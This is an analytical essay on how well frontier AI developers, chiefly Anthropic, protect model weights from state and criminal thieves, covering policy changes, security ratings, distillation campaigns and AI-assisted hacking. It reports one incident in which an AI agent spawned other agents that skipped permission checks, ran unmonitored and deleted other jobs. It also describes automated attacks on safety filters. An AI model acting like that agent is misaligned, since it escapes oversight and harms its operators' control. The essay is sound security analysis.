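| 3.0, February 2026 | Significantly help threat actors, such as moderately resourced teams with expert support, to cause harm far beyond COVID-19 | At least ASL-3 | Roughly SL4 |
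| 3.3, May 2026, unchanged in 3.4 | Stand in for the scarce experts needed for new weapons with effects like those of COVID-19 or worse | At least ASL-3 | Roughly SL4 |

Version 3.0 removed the word "state" from the threshold, although a state programme can still count as a threat actor. It also removed radiological and nuclear weapons. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (2026), point out that Anthropic did not explain removing these weapons, and suggest that the company may now think them unlikely to cause a catastrophe on the scale it has in mind. The removal matters for the exclusion of states because governments are far more likely than small teams to build a nuclear weapon, and a model that helped a government build one would not cross the new threshold.

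The May 2026 wording includes an example of the kind of team Anthropic has in mind, a programme with millions of dollars and the support of recent PhDs from leading universities. The model would have to supply what the team could otherwise get only by recruiting one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists. Such a team could also afford a serious attempt to steal the weights. If it had $4 million and spent half on the theft, its budget for the attempt would be twice RAND's limit for an OC3 attacker. It would still lack a state's wiretaps and legal cover, but it would no longer be the small group of beginners that Anthropic designed ASL-3 around.

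If security should match the threat, a model that helps well-resourced teams needs protection against well-resourced thieves. That principle therefore cannot explain why Anthropic's own plan for such models falls short of what the company recommends.

For the models Anthropic had released by summer 2026, the argument depends on a judgement about what they can do. According to a news item on the brokerage site Webull, the company's August risk report stops short of saying that its models can replace the scarce experts, and rates the risk from new kinds of weapon as low, with substantial uncertainty. If that judgement is right, ASL-3's limited scope still roughly fits the danger from weapons, apart from the possibility that a state passes the weights on. Otherwise, Anthropic is already below the security it recommends to everyone.

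The argument from fit is different for AI research. When Anthropic excluded insiders in 2025, it also considered models that could do an entry-level researcher's work. It said the main danger from such a model was that it would sabotage the company from within, which does not usually depend on theft. That may be right for such a model, but a rival state would want a model that can speed up a whole research programme for its own use. The old policy accordingly required security against states at the higher research threshold, and *SL5 Standard for AI Security* names automated AI research as a primary reason for SL5.

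### Did stronger security arrive with stronger models?

Anthropic built its original policy on if-then commitments, which required stricter safeguards once a model reached a certain level of ability. Security against states is expensive and slows research, and a company that bought it for a model with little ability would waste money that could go to other safety work. Google DeepMind's framework uses the same approach. It works if the company notices when a model has reached the next level and has the next set of safeguards ready.

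Anthropic activated ASL-3 early, as a precaution, but by then the standard protected against fewer attackers than the company had planned in 2023. Its scope no longer included states that target Anthropic or employees with access to the weights.

Karnofsky's account of Anthropic's preparations for ASL-3 helps explain this. Some staff believed the standard should stop even technically sophisticated colleagues with authorised access from stealing the weights, which he considers unrealistic in the time available. Others thought it did not cover such colleagues, and he suspects Anthropic would have met this less demanding requirement even without its limits on outgoing data. He still credits the policy with increasing the company's investment in security, but his account suggests that Anthropic did not settle exactly what the standard covered until late in the process.

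Anthropic deliberately left the next stage, ASL-4, largely undefined, hoping that governments would see the danger and help by the time it was needed. It then dropped ASL-4 in the 2026 rewrite. In its defense, Anthropic had not declared any model to be over the thresholds that would have triggered ASL-4, so it had missed no deadline. But an if-then commitment is useful mainly because it will bind the company later, and Anthropic withdrew this one when its leaders thought the thresholds might be less than two years away.

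Evidence since then suggests that they may be closer. Anthropic reported signs in August that its models were getting faster at automated research and development, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). rud.is adds that the models did too well on Anthropic's best task-based tests of this ability for the results to rule much out. In its roadmap, Anthropic considers it plausible that its systems could automate or dramatically speed up the work of large research teams as soon as early 2027.

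The security work is on a slower schedule. The task force behind the SL5 standard is aiming for 2028 or 2029. If research automation arrived in early 2027, SL5 would follow between one and nearly three years later. Anthropic's own plans for early 2027 include a mock secure research environment and a way to check that a model's output comes from the right weights. Both are useful preparation, but neither would by itself stop an intelligence service from stealing the weights.

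Anthropic has a sensible argument for the order of its security work. In May 2026 it postponed the first phase of its most ambitious security projects from 15 May to 30 September to work on a long list of ordinary improvements. Karnofsky had worried that the focus on weights had drawn effort away from such "unsexy" work. Attackers usually take the easiest way in, so fixing many small weaknesses may reduce the risk more than one major new defence. However, the target date for most of these improvements is July 2027, which is later than Anthropic's earliest date for automated research.

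It is also hard to tell when a model has reached the next stage. Anthropic describes a "zone of ambiguity" in which it can no longer show that a risk is low but also cannot show that it is high. In biology, its models passed most of the quick tests, and an extensive laboratory trial gave ambiguous results. Such trials also take so long that more powerful models are out by the time they finish. When Anthropic was unsure whether a model needed ASL-3 safeguards, it adopted them early. That was manageable, but doing the same for ASL-4 would have meant accepting severe burdens based on unclear evidence.

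The threshold for automated research has become more precise, but it is not well suited to judging the risk of theft. Under version 3.4, a model crosses it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed for reasons that probably include automation. Doubling is a demanding standard. If computing power and better methods normally make training 9 times more effective in a year, doubling the speed of progress would make it 9 × 9 = 81 times more effective in a year.

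Suppose AI tools were doing a large share of the research, but progress from other sources had slowed enough to keep the overall pace the same. Anthropic says it would not then consider the acceleration test met. That makes sense if the test is meant to detect the start of runaway progress. But a foreign government deciding whether to steal the model would care about how much research the model could do, and a steady pace at Anthropic would not make it less useful to that government.

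Staging is still a good principle, but Anthropic has not carried it through for state attackers. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* offers a better version, in which the task force would start on the slow parts now and leave the burdensome working practices inactive until a model needs them. Until someone sets a date or a trigger for the stronger standard, the prospect of adopting it later is a weak reason for leaving states out today.

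### Would one developer fall behind by acting alone?

Anthropic's main argument in version 3.0 is about collective action, since the total risk from AI depends on what every developer does. If a careful company paused to build strong protections while others went ahead without them, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic adds that this situation had not yet arisen but looked likely enough to prepare for.

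Karnofsky does not think a pause by Anthropic would persuade anyone else to slow down, because some companies not far behind the leaders would treat it as an opportunity. He also does not expect it to alarm governments while the evidence of danger is unclear. Under the old commitment, he says, declaring that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds could have forced Anthropic to stop, so staff were under "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that it had not. He does not believe they made unreasonable calls, but he wanted to remove the temptation.

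The best part of Karnofsky's case is that a security commitment can make everyone less safe if it encourages a company to underestimate its own models, because outsiders rely on those estimates. Karnofsky works for Anthropic and helped write the new policy, so he has an interest in defending it, but here he is admitting a weakness in the company's risk assessments.

Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund, writing in their own names on the blog of GovAI, an AI policy research organisation, say the rewritten policy weakens Anthropic's future security commitments but does not lower any protection already in place. By their account, Anthropic began from strong protections under the old policy, and an escape clause in a footnote let it lower them if competitors did not have similar ones. It now begins from weaker protections and will strengthen them if competitors strengthen theirs or if it has a clear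 lead.

Their first reaction was rather negative, but they became more positive on a closer reading. They think Anthropic could have kept its promise to pause and fallen behind, or kept the promise and then used the escape clause, which would have tempted it to play down the added risk. They prefer what it did, which was to drop the promise openly and publish regular risk reports and a roadmap. They still worry that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments, and that Anthropic will mostly be "grading its own homework".

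Many critics objected to the broken promise more than to the new policy. In the LessWrong comments on Karnofsky's post, one critic reports that Anthropic employees had said on more than a dozen occasions that the old policy bound the company, and calls the change from an unconditional to a conditional commitment "massive". Karnofsky replies that his own writing had always discussed escape clauses and relied on regulation to make such commitments work. Both accounts can be true, since staff may have described the policy as firmer than it was once its footnotes were taken into account. People who rely on a security claim therefore face the risk that a company will abandon a voluntary promise about future models before those models exist.

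Williams and Freund also point out that, if the problem is collective action, Anthropic should by its own logic be pushing harder for regulation. Anthropic has since published a policy framework for advanced AI. It has also set itself the goals of producing a proposal for giving independent evaluators deeper access to AI companies by December 2026 and a framework for controlling the pace of AI development by January 2027. These steps partly answer the criticism, although a proposal does not bind any competitor.

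The collective action argument is also weaker for security than for most other safety measures. A company that delays a product to test it for dangerous behaviour gives up part of its lead and gets little back, whereas securing its weights protects that lead, because a rival who steals them gets the benefit of the training without paying for it. If Anthropic needs to stay at the frontier to do useful safety research, it has a reason to make theft hard whatever its competitors do.

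Nevo explains why this private incentive is not enough. A company bears only a fraction of the harm from a theft or hidden sabotage but pays the whole cost of preventing it, and competitors who spend less can move faster. Slower releases are also a certain loss, whereas theft by a state only might happen. A company could therefore rationally choose much less security than would be best for everyone else. This supports Anthropic's claim that the problem needs a collective solution. It also means that the security a company can manage while racing is a poor guide to how much the public needs.

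Williams and Freund suggest that Anthropic could have promised more without promising to pause, for example by committing to a minimum number of staff or a minimum budget for its safety goals. A budget for moving towards SL4 would be one such commitment. It would take money and some management attention, but the company would not have to stop training models if it missed a deadline. The competition argument is a good reason not to promise unconditionally to reach SL4 before going any further, but a much weaker reason not to make any firm promise about getting there.

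Anthropic keeps two conditional commitments for models that could automate or dramatically accelerate research. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay its own work as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make that argument, it will match their overall protection, again delaying if necessary. Neither commitment applies in a close race where even one serious competitor is careless. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in that case, but it has not committed to doing so. It described the same situation when explaining why it could not promise SL4 unilaterally.

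## How exposed are developers to state attackers now?

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic appears to have reached SL4, which Anthropic said it could not promise on its own. On 4 December 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that security assessments put both companies at or just below SL3, which should stop criminal gangs and other attackers without a state's resources. This evidence comes from unnamed sources, former officials and the companies themselves, not from published audits. There is stronger evidence that foreign companies and states want the capabilities of frontier models.

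### The *Financial Times* report

According to Faisal, the newspaper got the rating from two people familiar with the matter. Faisal and the Israeli outlet ynet, in *חשש בארה"ב* (2026), both put the companies at the third level or slightly below it. Mehta (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*, writes "at or below Level 3", which could even mean SL1. The narrower wording is probably accurate, since two of the three retellings use it.

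Anthropic disputed how the assessments were characterised and said that RAND had carried them out without access to its internal systems. That reply is the basis for naming RAND as the assessor. Reuters could not independently verify the story, and neither company immediately responded to its request for comment.

Lack of access makes an outsider's assessment less reliable. An outsider can partly check a company against RAND's list of SL3 measures by reading its policies and interviewing staff. It is much harder to judge whether ten professional hackers would fail to steal the weights, because the assessor can't inspect the logs or stage a trial theft. The assessor could underrate a company that keeps some of its defences secret, or overrate one whose advertised defences have gaps. For example, an outsider who took the list of controls in Anthropic's August risk report at face value would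 probably overrate the company's security, because Anthropic has redacted some of the caveats.

The rating is still plausible for Anthropic, because the company's description of its security implies something similar. ASL-3, unlike SL3, doesn't cover attacks by employees with access to the weights. A company that did exactly what Anthropic claims could therefore meet SL3 against criminal gangs but miss it on insiders, which would be a known gap. If the assessors instead found weak defences against outside criminals, Anthropic would be falling short against attackers it says it can stop. Faisal doesn't say which measures were missing.

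Brianna Rosen, who used to work for the White House's National Security Council and has looked into both companies' security, told the *Financial Times* that they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3". She may have reached this judgement independently or relied on the same information as the two unnamed sources. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser who once led intelligence operations at the National Security Agency (NSA), thinks the companies spend too little on security given the dangers they describe, and that they "should frankly be required to do a lot more". She did not say which security level they meet.

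Anthropic's objection matters little for state attackers, because the company had already conceded in August that it did not meet the standard for stopping the most capable of them. Neither SL3 nor a level just below it is meant to withstand an OC4 operation, and a leading cyber power can run many of those a year. So a capable state could have a good chance of stealing model weights without making OpenAI or Anthropic one of its few top priorities.

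Rosen also wants the US government to share classified threat assessments with AI companies, according to Mehta. A company's exposure depends partly on what foreign intelligence services can do and whether they are already trying to attack it. Anthropic cannot, for example, count the undisclosed software flaws that another country holds. The people who know most about these services work for governments.

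### What else is known about the defences

Two and a half years before the *Financial Times* story, Gladstone AI, a consultancy that advises US federal agencies, had reached an even harsher judgement. The Washington Times (2024) reported that the firm had met insiders from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and other developers and found very poor protection against espionage. Gladstone would not say which companies had which problems, because it wanted to protect its sources, so outsiders cannot check whether a company has since fixed them. Lisa Thiergart's remark in 2025 that some researchers still kept weights on laptops has the same limitation. Both accounts suggest that the industry started with weak security, and Gladstone's predates Anthropic's ASL-3 controls by almost a year.

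The companies have since done a good deal to protect themselves from spies. Constantin (2026), in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*, summarizes a *Financial Times* investigation from November. OpenAI has hired from the CIA and put turnstiles and "tented spaces" in its offices. Its head of corporate security spent nearly 24 years at the FBI, and its board includes Paul Nakasone, the retired general who once ran the NSA. Anthropic has recruited former intelligence staff to watch for risks among its own employees. At Meta, even a senior vice-president needs approval to visit the Superintelligence Lab's building.

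These measures deal mostly with people and buildings, where developers have historically been lax. They would make it harder for a visitor to enter a restricted room or for a recruited employee to act unnoticed, but would do little against an intruder already inside the network. They also show effort rather than results, since a company can spend heavily on security and still be easy for a state to steal from.

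Anthropic writes in its safety roadmap that it hopes to stay highly protected against most attackers but "cannot assure a specific level of effectiveness against future attackers". It aims to complete "a strong majority" of its planned basic improvements. An independent review would help outsiders judge how much work remains. According to the blogger thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees the company, could request an external review of the August risk report but had not done so.

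### Do states want the weights?

The most visible attempts to copy frontier models have used distillation through ordinary customer accounts. A developer sends a rival's model a very large number of questions and trains its own model to produce similar answers, without obtaining the rival's weights.

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies of running distillation attacks on Claude. According to the column *Why AI Companies Are Suddenly Worried About Theft* (2026), they used 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges. That averages about 670 exchanges per account, which would not make any one account look especially busy. In its August report, according to rud.is, Anthropic counts a distillation attack as successful if the attacker collects roughly 10,000 transcripts and the resulting model gets measurably better at dangerous tasks. Even at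 100 exchanges per transcript, 16 million exchanges would fill 160,000 transcripts.

The accusations continued in September, when Anthropic named Moonshot and DeepSeek among the Chinese developers it accuses of copying its models (The Next Web, *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons*, 2026). That month, the NSA, the US cybersecurity agency CISA and the FBI issued a joint advisory on distillation.

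Distillation on this scale shows strong demand for the capabilities of American models, but it isn't evidence that anyone has stolen weights. Distillation requires no break-in, and skill at running thousands of fake accounts may not help an organisation get into a guarded data centre. The accused are also companies, and a company's desire to catch up with a competitor doesn't prove that its government has ordered a theft.

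Distillation could even reduce the demand for stolen weights, because a developer that can learn most of what it wants from Claude's answers has less reason to risk stealing the weights. It is an imperfect substitute, though, because a distilled model learns only from the answers its makers collected, while stolen weights provide everything the original model can do.

Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) provides more direct evidence about states. It includes suspected state-sponsored groups among those that used Claude for cyber operations the company disrupted. These groups had to work under Anthropic's monitoring and could lose their accounts at any time. A private copy of the model would remove both constraints, so they have a reason to want one. However, Anthropic's evidence concerns misuse of its service, not attempts to steal the weights.

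In a filing with the US financial regulator before its stock market listing, Anthropic also wrote that "individuals seeking employment under false identities" had targeted it and that it expected more of them. It warned that state-backed actors and competitors could pressure existing staff. A company preparing to sell shares has good legal reasons to list every risk it can think of, so this warning is weak evidence that such pressure has occurred. The statement about false identities is better evidence because Anthropic says it has already happened.

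An applicant who uses a false name isn't necessarily a spy, since some only want the salary. But if even a few of Anthropic's false applicants work for a capable intelligence service, they are using a method that RAND's experts thought such services could use far better than weaker attackers.

On 2 December, in the same week as the *Financial Times* story, the NSA warned that undisclosed discoveries by leading AI companies posed a "significant threat" to cryptographic systems, according to Faisal. ynet adds that US authorities did not consider the threat immediate or widespread. Even so, such discoveries would give states a further motive to attack developers, because they would be very valuable to governments that have been storing other countries' encrypted messages in the hope of reading them later.

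An intelligence service looking for these discoveries might search researchers' files and never touch the weights. But it would be breaking into the same companies and could look for both once inside. The discoveries also make it more likely that a state will treat an AI developer as a top priority. The relevant attacker would then be OC5, which even an SL4 system might not stop.

### Why Anthropic expects theft to become harder to prevent

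According to rud.is's summary of its August report, Anthropic says protecting the weights will get harder because more places will hold them, attackers will become more skilled and theft will bring greater rewards.

Anthropic is bringing new computing capacity online with several providers, whose security varies. *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* argues that a model's weights are no safer than the least secure company that hosts them, because a thief needs only one copy and will look for the easiest place to get it. Suppose a capable attacker has a 1 per cent chance each year of stealing the weights from the developer itself and a 2 per cent chance at each of three providers. If these risks are independent, the total is about 7 per cent, and most of it comes from the providers. Anthropic seems to take the problem seriously. In October it added goals for the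 physical security of data centres and the security of its computing platforms, because it is building more data centres of its own.

The company also expects the models to improve faster than its defences, making attackers too sophisticated for it to stop reliably. This is the least certain of the three reasons, because defenders can use AI too. Anthropic has built an automated system that attacks the filters meant to stop its models from helping with biological weapons, and compared it with outside specialists who had competed for rewards by trying to beat the same filters. Across eight questions and three generations of filter, the system beat the best human attempt in 23 of the 24 combinations and matched it in the other. It took one or two days, while the human competitions had run for weeks or months.

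The experiment shows how quickly AI can find weaknesses in a defence, although it tested filters rather than the security of weights. Anthropic can run such a system before attackers do and fix what it finds. But fixing a flaw often takes longer than finding it, particularly when the fix involves replacing hardware at another company. An attacker also needs to find only one flaw that Anthropic has missed.

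The last reason is that stealing the weights becomes more attractive as other ways of getting at Claude's abilities become more expensive. Anthropic is closing those other routes by checking customers more strictly, limiting the accounts whose data it does not keep, and making distillation harder. One defence against distillation has a smaller model paraphrase the notes Claude writes between steps of a task, so that a copier has less to learn from. A foreign developer that could get a good enough copy by distillation for $5 million would have little reason to support a theft costing $20 million, but the theft would be cheaper if Anthropic's defences raised the cost of distillation to $30 million.

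This effect is probably still small. In mid-July the new distillation defences covered only one model, Fable 5, and Anthropic called them "not yet highly robust" against deliberate attempts to get round them. The effect also matters less for a state that wants an unmonitored copy for its own secret work, since distillation was always a poor substitute for having one. But the reasoning is sound, so developers need to protect the weights more as they get better at protecting the version of a model that customers use.

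### What the known incidents can show

Several security incidents at frontier developers have become public, but none of those described here involved a known theft of weights. In 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and read employees' discussions about AI designs, according to a *New York Times* story retold in ZeroHedge's *Ex Trump NSC Official Fears OpenAI Completely Penetrated*. The breach raised fears of Chinese espionage, but it is not attributed to any state in this account.

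In October 2026 authorities arrested an OpenAI engineer accused of hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. The engineer has pleaded not guilty. TechSpot's *OpenAI employee arrested* (2026) reports that OpenAI saw no sign that anyone had accessed its weights.

In an April 2026 incident, contractors at companies that label Anthropic's data exploited a flaw in a data collection platform to get a key that gave them access to several models, including the unreleased Mythos Preview. rud.is reports that they did not reach any weights and that Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it. But Mythos Preview had been reachable for about two weeks by then, and a state's professionals would presumably try harder than these contractors to avoid detection.

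The absence of a publicly confirmed theft by a state is little reassurance, because such a theft could easily stay secret. Publishing stolen weights reveals the leak, but a state that wants a private advantage has good reason to hide its copy. It won't demand a ransom, and the developer still has the original, so the developer may not notice the theft. A developer that does notice may decide not to tell the public, or the government may ask it not to. The public learned of OpenAI's 2023 breach only in July 2024.

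The lack of a public report is only weak evidence that no state has stolen a model. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that some state has already copied a particular model, and that the public would hear about one in five such thefts. If no report appears, the analyst should lower the estimate only to about 26 per cent. Thefts by criminals who demanded a ransom would be much easier to notice. If the public heard about nine in ten of those, the lack of a report would lower a 30 per cent estimate to about 4 per cent.

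The 30 per cent figure is invented, but past espionage is a reason not to start with an estimate near zero. Researchers at Harvard and the University of California, Berkeley, have catalogued more than 300 severe incidents of Chinese cyber-espionage and intellectual property theft between 1995 and 2024.

The best reason to take the absence of alarms more seriously is the size of the model weights. Because Anthropic limits outgoing data, a thief working over the network has to either copy the weights slowly or move enough data to be conspicuous. If an intruder could take 10 gigabytes a day without setting off an alarm, copying a 2-terabyte model would take 200 days, and Anthropic might well have replaced it with a better one by then. The absence of an alarm is therefore some evidence that nobody is stealing the weights over the network, but it is much weaker evidence that nobody at a data centre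 is copying them onto a disk.

It also depends on the alarm working, and Anthropic has missed other activity in its own systems. In one case rud.is describes, an employee gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. The agent started other agents that skipped the usual permission checks, and none of them was under automated monitoring. Anthropic discovered them only because one deleted many other jobs. An agent that had copied files without disrupting anything might have gone unnoticed. Anthropic has since added controls that would very likely have prevented this, and it aims to have central records of all its critical AI development by January 2027.

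In another case, for eleven months, a single setting turned off the biological weapons filters for Anthropic's data contractors and stopped the system from recording what the filters would have caught. These failures did not involve the weights, but they show that a log may contain no incidents because the monitoring is broken. If hired specialists tried to steal the weights and published how far they got, their results would be better evidence than a long period without a reported theft.

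## Does the line between state and non-state attackers stay in place?

A company's claim to stop non-state attackers can become false even if nothing at the company changes. If criminals get better tools, some will be able to do what only intelligence services could do when the company wrote its claim. AI has already made ordinary attacks much faster and cheaper. There is less evidence that it has given many small groups the rare skills that developers associate with states, but that evidence is growing.

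### How better tools move the line

Anthropic bases its exclusions partly on technique, since the roughly ten non-state groups it leaves out must be able to build new attack chains from zero-days. When Anthropic wrote the list in 2024, this skill was a fairly good sign of a state or someone with a state's resources.

Suppose 200 criminal groups are skilled enough to worry a frontier developer, and ten of them can build chains of zero-day exploits. Better AI tools then raise that number from ten to 60. If the exclusion is based on technique, the company's claim no longer covers the 50 additional groups, even though its wording hasn't changed. If the exclusion is based on a group's resources, the claim still covers them, and the company has promised to stop zero-day attacks with controls it designed for people who could not carry them out.

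Anthropic's wording allows both readings. Its list requires state-level means as well as the technique, which suggests that the 50 groups stay in scope. But it is unclear what counts as state-level means once software does the work of staff. A gang of five people running hundreds of AI agents has a small payroll but perhaps the output of a much larger organisation. In its February risk report, Anthropic also says its security programme protects weights against "most non-state attackers", and "most" could allow for a growing number of exceptions.

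The meaning of RAND's grades also changes over time. The OC3 limits can stay at ten people and $1 million for years while a team with those resources becomes able to do more. A system that would probably have stopped an OC3 operation in 2024 might not stop one in 2028, even though it still has every control on the SL3 list.

As attack techniques spread, a developer that defines attackers by their people and money has to improve its defence to keep covering the same attackers. If it defines them by technique instead, its defence can stay the same, but its security claim will cover fewer attackers.

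### What small groups do with AI

Anthropic's *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) examines 832 accounts that the company banned between March 2025 and March 2026 for using Claude for hacking. It matches each user's activity to MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attack techniques, and gives each user a risk score from 0 to 100. The score is the sum of the threat the user poses, the model's contribution, and the harm the user caused or could have caused.

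The share of users who scored medium or higher rose from about 33 per cent in the first six months to 56 per cent in the second. The users' own skill hardly predicted their scores. After the researchers removed skill from the score to avoid counting it twice, the correlation between skill and the remaining score was 0.28, so differences in skill account for only about 8 per cent of the variation.

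The riskiest users tended to use Claude at a later stage of an attack. Most users wanted help with preparation, and 560 of the 832 used it to develop malware. Only 54 used it for lateral movement, or spreading from one machine to others inside a network. Those 54 had an average score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for all users. In the second half of the year, more low- and mid-skill users asked for help with live operations such as lateral movement.

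The study is good evidence that unskilled attackers now attempt more, but weaker evidence that they succeed against hard targets. Guru and colleagues chose accounts for which they had enough detail, and they accept that better detection may explain part of the rise. Their score measures how worrying a case is and doesn't predict whether the attack would work. Stealing a frontier model's weights would probably require skill in attacking cloud infrastructure, and such attacks were notably less common in the data than in real-world hacking generally.

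Anthropic's September threat report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), gives examples of small groups using the techniques themselves. Anthropic writes that AI has "collapsed the labor and tooling gap" between state-sponsored operations and individuals. One Chinese-speaking group, which included two undergraduates, used AI agents to take apart the software of network appliances, guess where the flaws were, write code to exploit them and test that code on laboratory copies. One of these workflows produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month.

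In another case, a lone French-speaking hacktivist used Claude to write an exploit for a previously undocumented flaw in WordPress, a popular program for running websites. The exploit worked on at least four sites. The hacktivist paid nothing for the AI because the campaign used access keys stolen from Anthropic's customers.

These cases weaken the link between zero-days and state resources, but they don't show that a student or an activist can steal a frontier model. Some of the students' dozen findings may turn out to be harmless bugs, and a flaw in website software is much less than a chain of exploits that reaches the weights. Anthropic also chose the cases because they were notable and warns that they aren't typical. CyberScoop's headline, *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds*, fairly describes the scale of some campaigns but doesn't indicate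 how well guarded the victims were.

One Russian-speaking criminal group attacked roughly thirty AI companies in about four days, with the stated goal of gaining access to an unreleased Claude model. According to Anthropic, the group tried more than a dozen routes and all of them failed. The group wanted to use the model and is not known to have tried to steal the weights, so its failure is only modest support for Anthropic's security claim. The attacks do show that a gang with AI tools will seek out a frontier developer's most valuable models.

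### What a model can do without help

The best evidence about the near future comes from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests models on simulated company networks. Its hardest network, Zero Energy, has strong security controls and no deliberately planted flaws. In AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026), both OpenAI models broke in and finished the task in every completed run, but an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never did.

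KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra solved the network in all twelve runs at a median cost of $168, and that its fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes. RAND's weakest attacker, a hobbyist with $1,000, could afford five runs at the median cost.

A hobbyist could not get this result today just by paying for access to the models, because AISI had switched off the safeguards that block hacking requests. No security team was watching the network, and a configuration mistake gave the models more internal access at the start than AISI had intended. A frontier developer has staff looking for intruders and limits on how fast data can leave. The test is therefore better evidence about finding a way through a network than about getting terabytes of weights out of one unnoticed.

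The safeguards are a temporary obstacle, because users can remove them from open models, whose weights are public. KBY Technologies reports that open models trail the best closed ones by four to six months, and that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) expects open models to reach similar hacking ability during 2027.

AI cannot give a criminal gang a state's wiretaps or legal cover, and states are using AI too. Anthropic describes an operation, consistent with Russian state espionage, in which AI agents checked whether security products recognised the operation's malware and rebuilt it until those products no longer did. The best intelligence services may therefore stay as far ahead of criminals as they are now.

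States' lead over other attackers gives little reassurance to a developer whose security claim excludes states. Whether the developer's defences hold depends on how capable the attacker is, even if other attackers are more capable. If a criminal group in 2027 can do what a state could do in 2024, it may get past defences built to stop the criminal groups of 2024.

### Faster attacks on old weaknesses

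The NCSC's findings on real attacks are more reassuring. In *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (24 November 2026), three NCSC staff described a marked rise since September in attacks that use "agentic offensive frameworks", programs that let an AI model plan and carry out a break-in. Their makers designed them for security testing, but criminals now use them with cheap open models or illegally resold access to better ones.

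*UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the agency found the attackers quicker, more persistent and cheaper to run, but that none of the weaknesses they exploited were new. The agency also called the attacks noisy, and so easy to detect, and thought good security practice would prevent nearly all of them.

*UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (Johnson, 2026) describes an attack on a healthcare organisation in Argentina that fits this pattern. The attacker named the target and asked the model for a way in, with almost no further instruction. After 90 minutes the agent had found and exploited an SQL injection flaw, a mistake in how a website handles database queries. Programmers have known how to avoid this mistake for decades.

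This is good news for bounded claims. If most criminals still exploit old weaknesses, they have not yet adopted the technique that Anthropic excludes, and a developer that patches promptly should stop them. Cheap, persistent attacks are a much greater threat to a hospital with neglected servers than to a company that blocks unapproved software and requires physical security keys.

The NCSC's finding and Anthropic's are compatible, because the NCSC describes what many British organisations report, while Anthropic chose its most striking cases. Both matter to a frontier developer, which gets the same mass attacks as everyone else but is also one of the few targets worth a criminal's best zero-day. Organisations can report only the attacks they notice, so the NCSC's evidence probably understates the use of unknown flaws. The agency warns that later frameworks may be harder to notice.

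Defenders also use AI. Martin (2026), in *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, quotes the NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, on how quickly software makers now find and fix flaws. Some fix hundreds in a single update, and the project behind the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system on most servers, patched more than a thousand in one month. Each flaw that a software maker fixes first leaves attackers with one fewer zero-day. If this pace continues, new attack chains could become harder to build even as the tools for building them improve.

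Defenders can't yet automate as much of their work, though. David Chismon of the NCSC argues that an attacking program gets a clear signal when an exploit works, but a defensive program often gets no such signal. Defensive programs also act on systems that people depend on. Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, gives Chismon's example of a patch that takes down a company's remote access. A mistake like that can do as much damage as an attack, so a person has to weigh each action, which slows the defence.

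Guru and colleagues expect AI to favour defenders in the long run, after a difficult transition. Frontier developers are better placed than most to get through it because they have the strongest models first. If open models are four to six months behind, a developer has about that long to search its own systems for vulnerabilities with a new model before criminals can do the same without restrictions. This helps only if the developer can fix what it finds in that time.

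### Attackers who are partly states

Many attackers fit neither category well. A government may pay a criminal group for one job and ignore what the group does the rest of the year. A security claim that excludes state-backed attackers covers the group only when it is working for itself, even though its skill is the same in both cases.

Investigators used to see a polished operation as a sign of a state attacker, but Anthropic now writes that sophistication is no longer a reliable signal of who is behind an attack. Tools are not a reliable signal either. Martin reports an FBI warning that both criminals and state-sponsored groups use Artex, the framework getting the most attention in November.

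After a theft, neither the developer nor the public may be able to tell whether the claim covered it. A developer that lost its weights to a skilled criminal gang could sincerely believe a state was responsible, because it had thought only states could carry out such a theft. That belief would also be convenient, since a theft by a state would not break the developer's promise.

The Chinese-speaking students are a real example of the difficulty. They collected material in line with state intelligence priorities and probed the networks of foreign governments, which looks like work for a state. One had interned at a Chinese security company and was interviewing for an offensive hacking job at another. But Anthropic found that they concentrated their hands-on break-ins on victims inside China. They may have been working for an agency, hoping to impress one, or practising. Anthropic does not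 identify a government sponsor.

Companies that act with a government's knowledge are even harder to classify as state or non-state. Officials may know that a firm is copying a foreign competitor's technology and do nothing, without having asked for it. Some of the Chinese developers accused of distillation, the subject of the US agencies' September advisory, also have customers with state connections. CyberScoop mentions a user, likely affiliated with the Chinese military, whose data one of these developers passed on to Claude. This is evidence of a commercial relationship, but it does not show that the military directed the copying.

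It is more useful to ask what the government gives the firm than whether the firm is "state-sponsored". If the government tolerates the firm, its staff need not fear prosecution at home. This legal cover is one of the things that distinguish RAND's OC4 from OC3. But tolerance does not give the firm intercepted communications or a stock of zero-days, so the firm is stronger than an ordinary industrial spy but weaker than an intelligence service.

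Employees whom a state recruits raise a different problem, because their power comes from their employer's trust. Anthropic's claim excludes anyone a state has compromised, so whether it covers an employee without access to the weights depends on whether a state has recruited that employee, which Anthropic can't know in advance.

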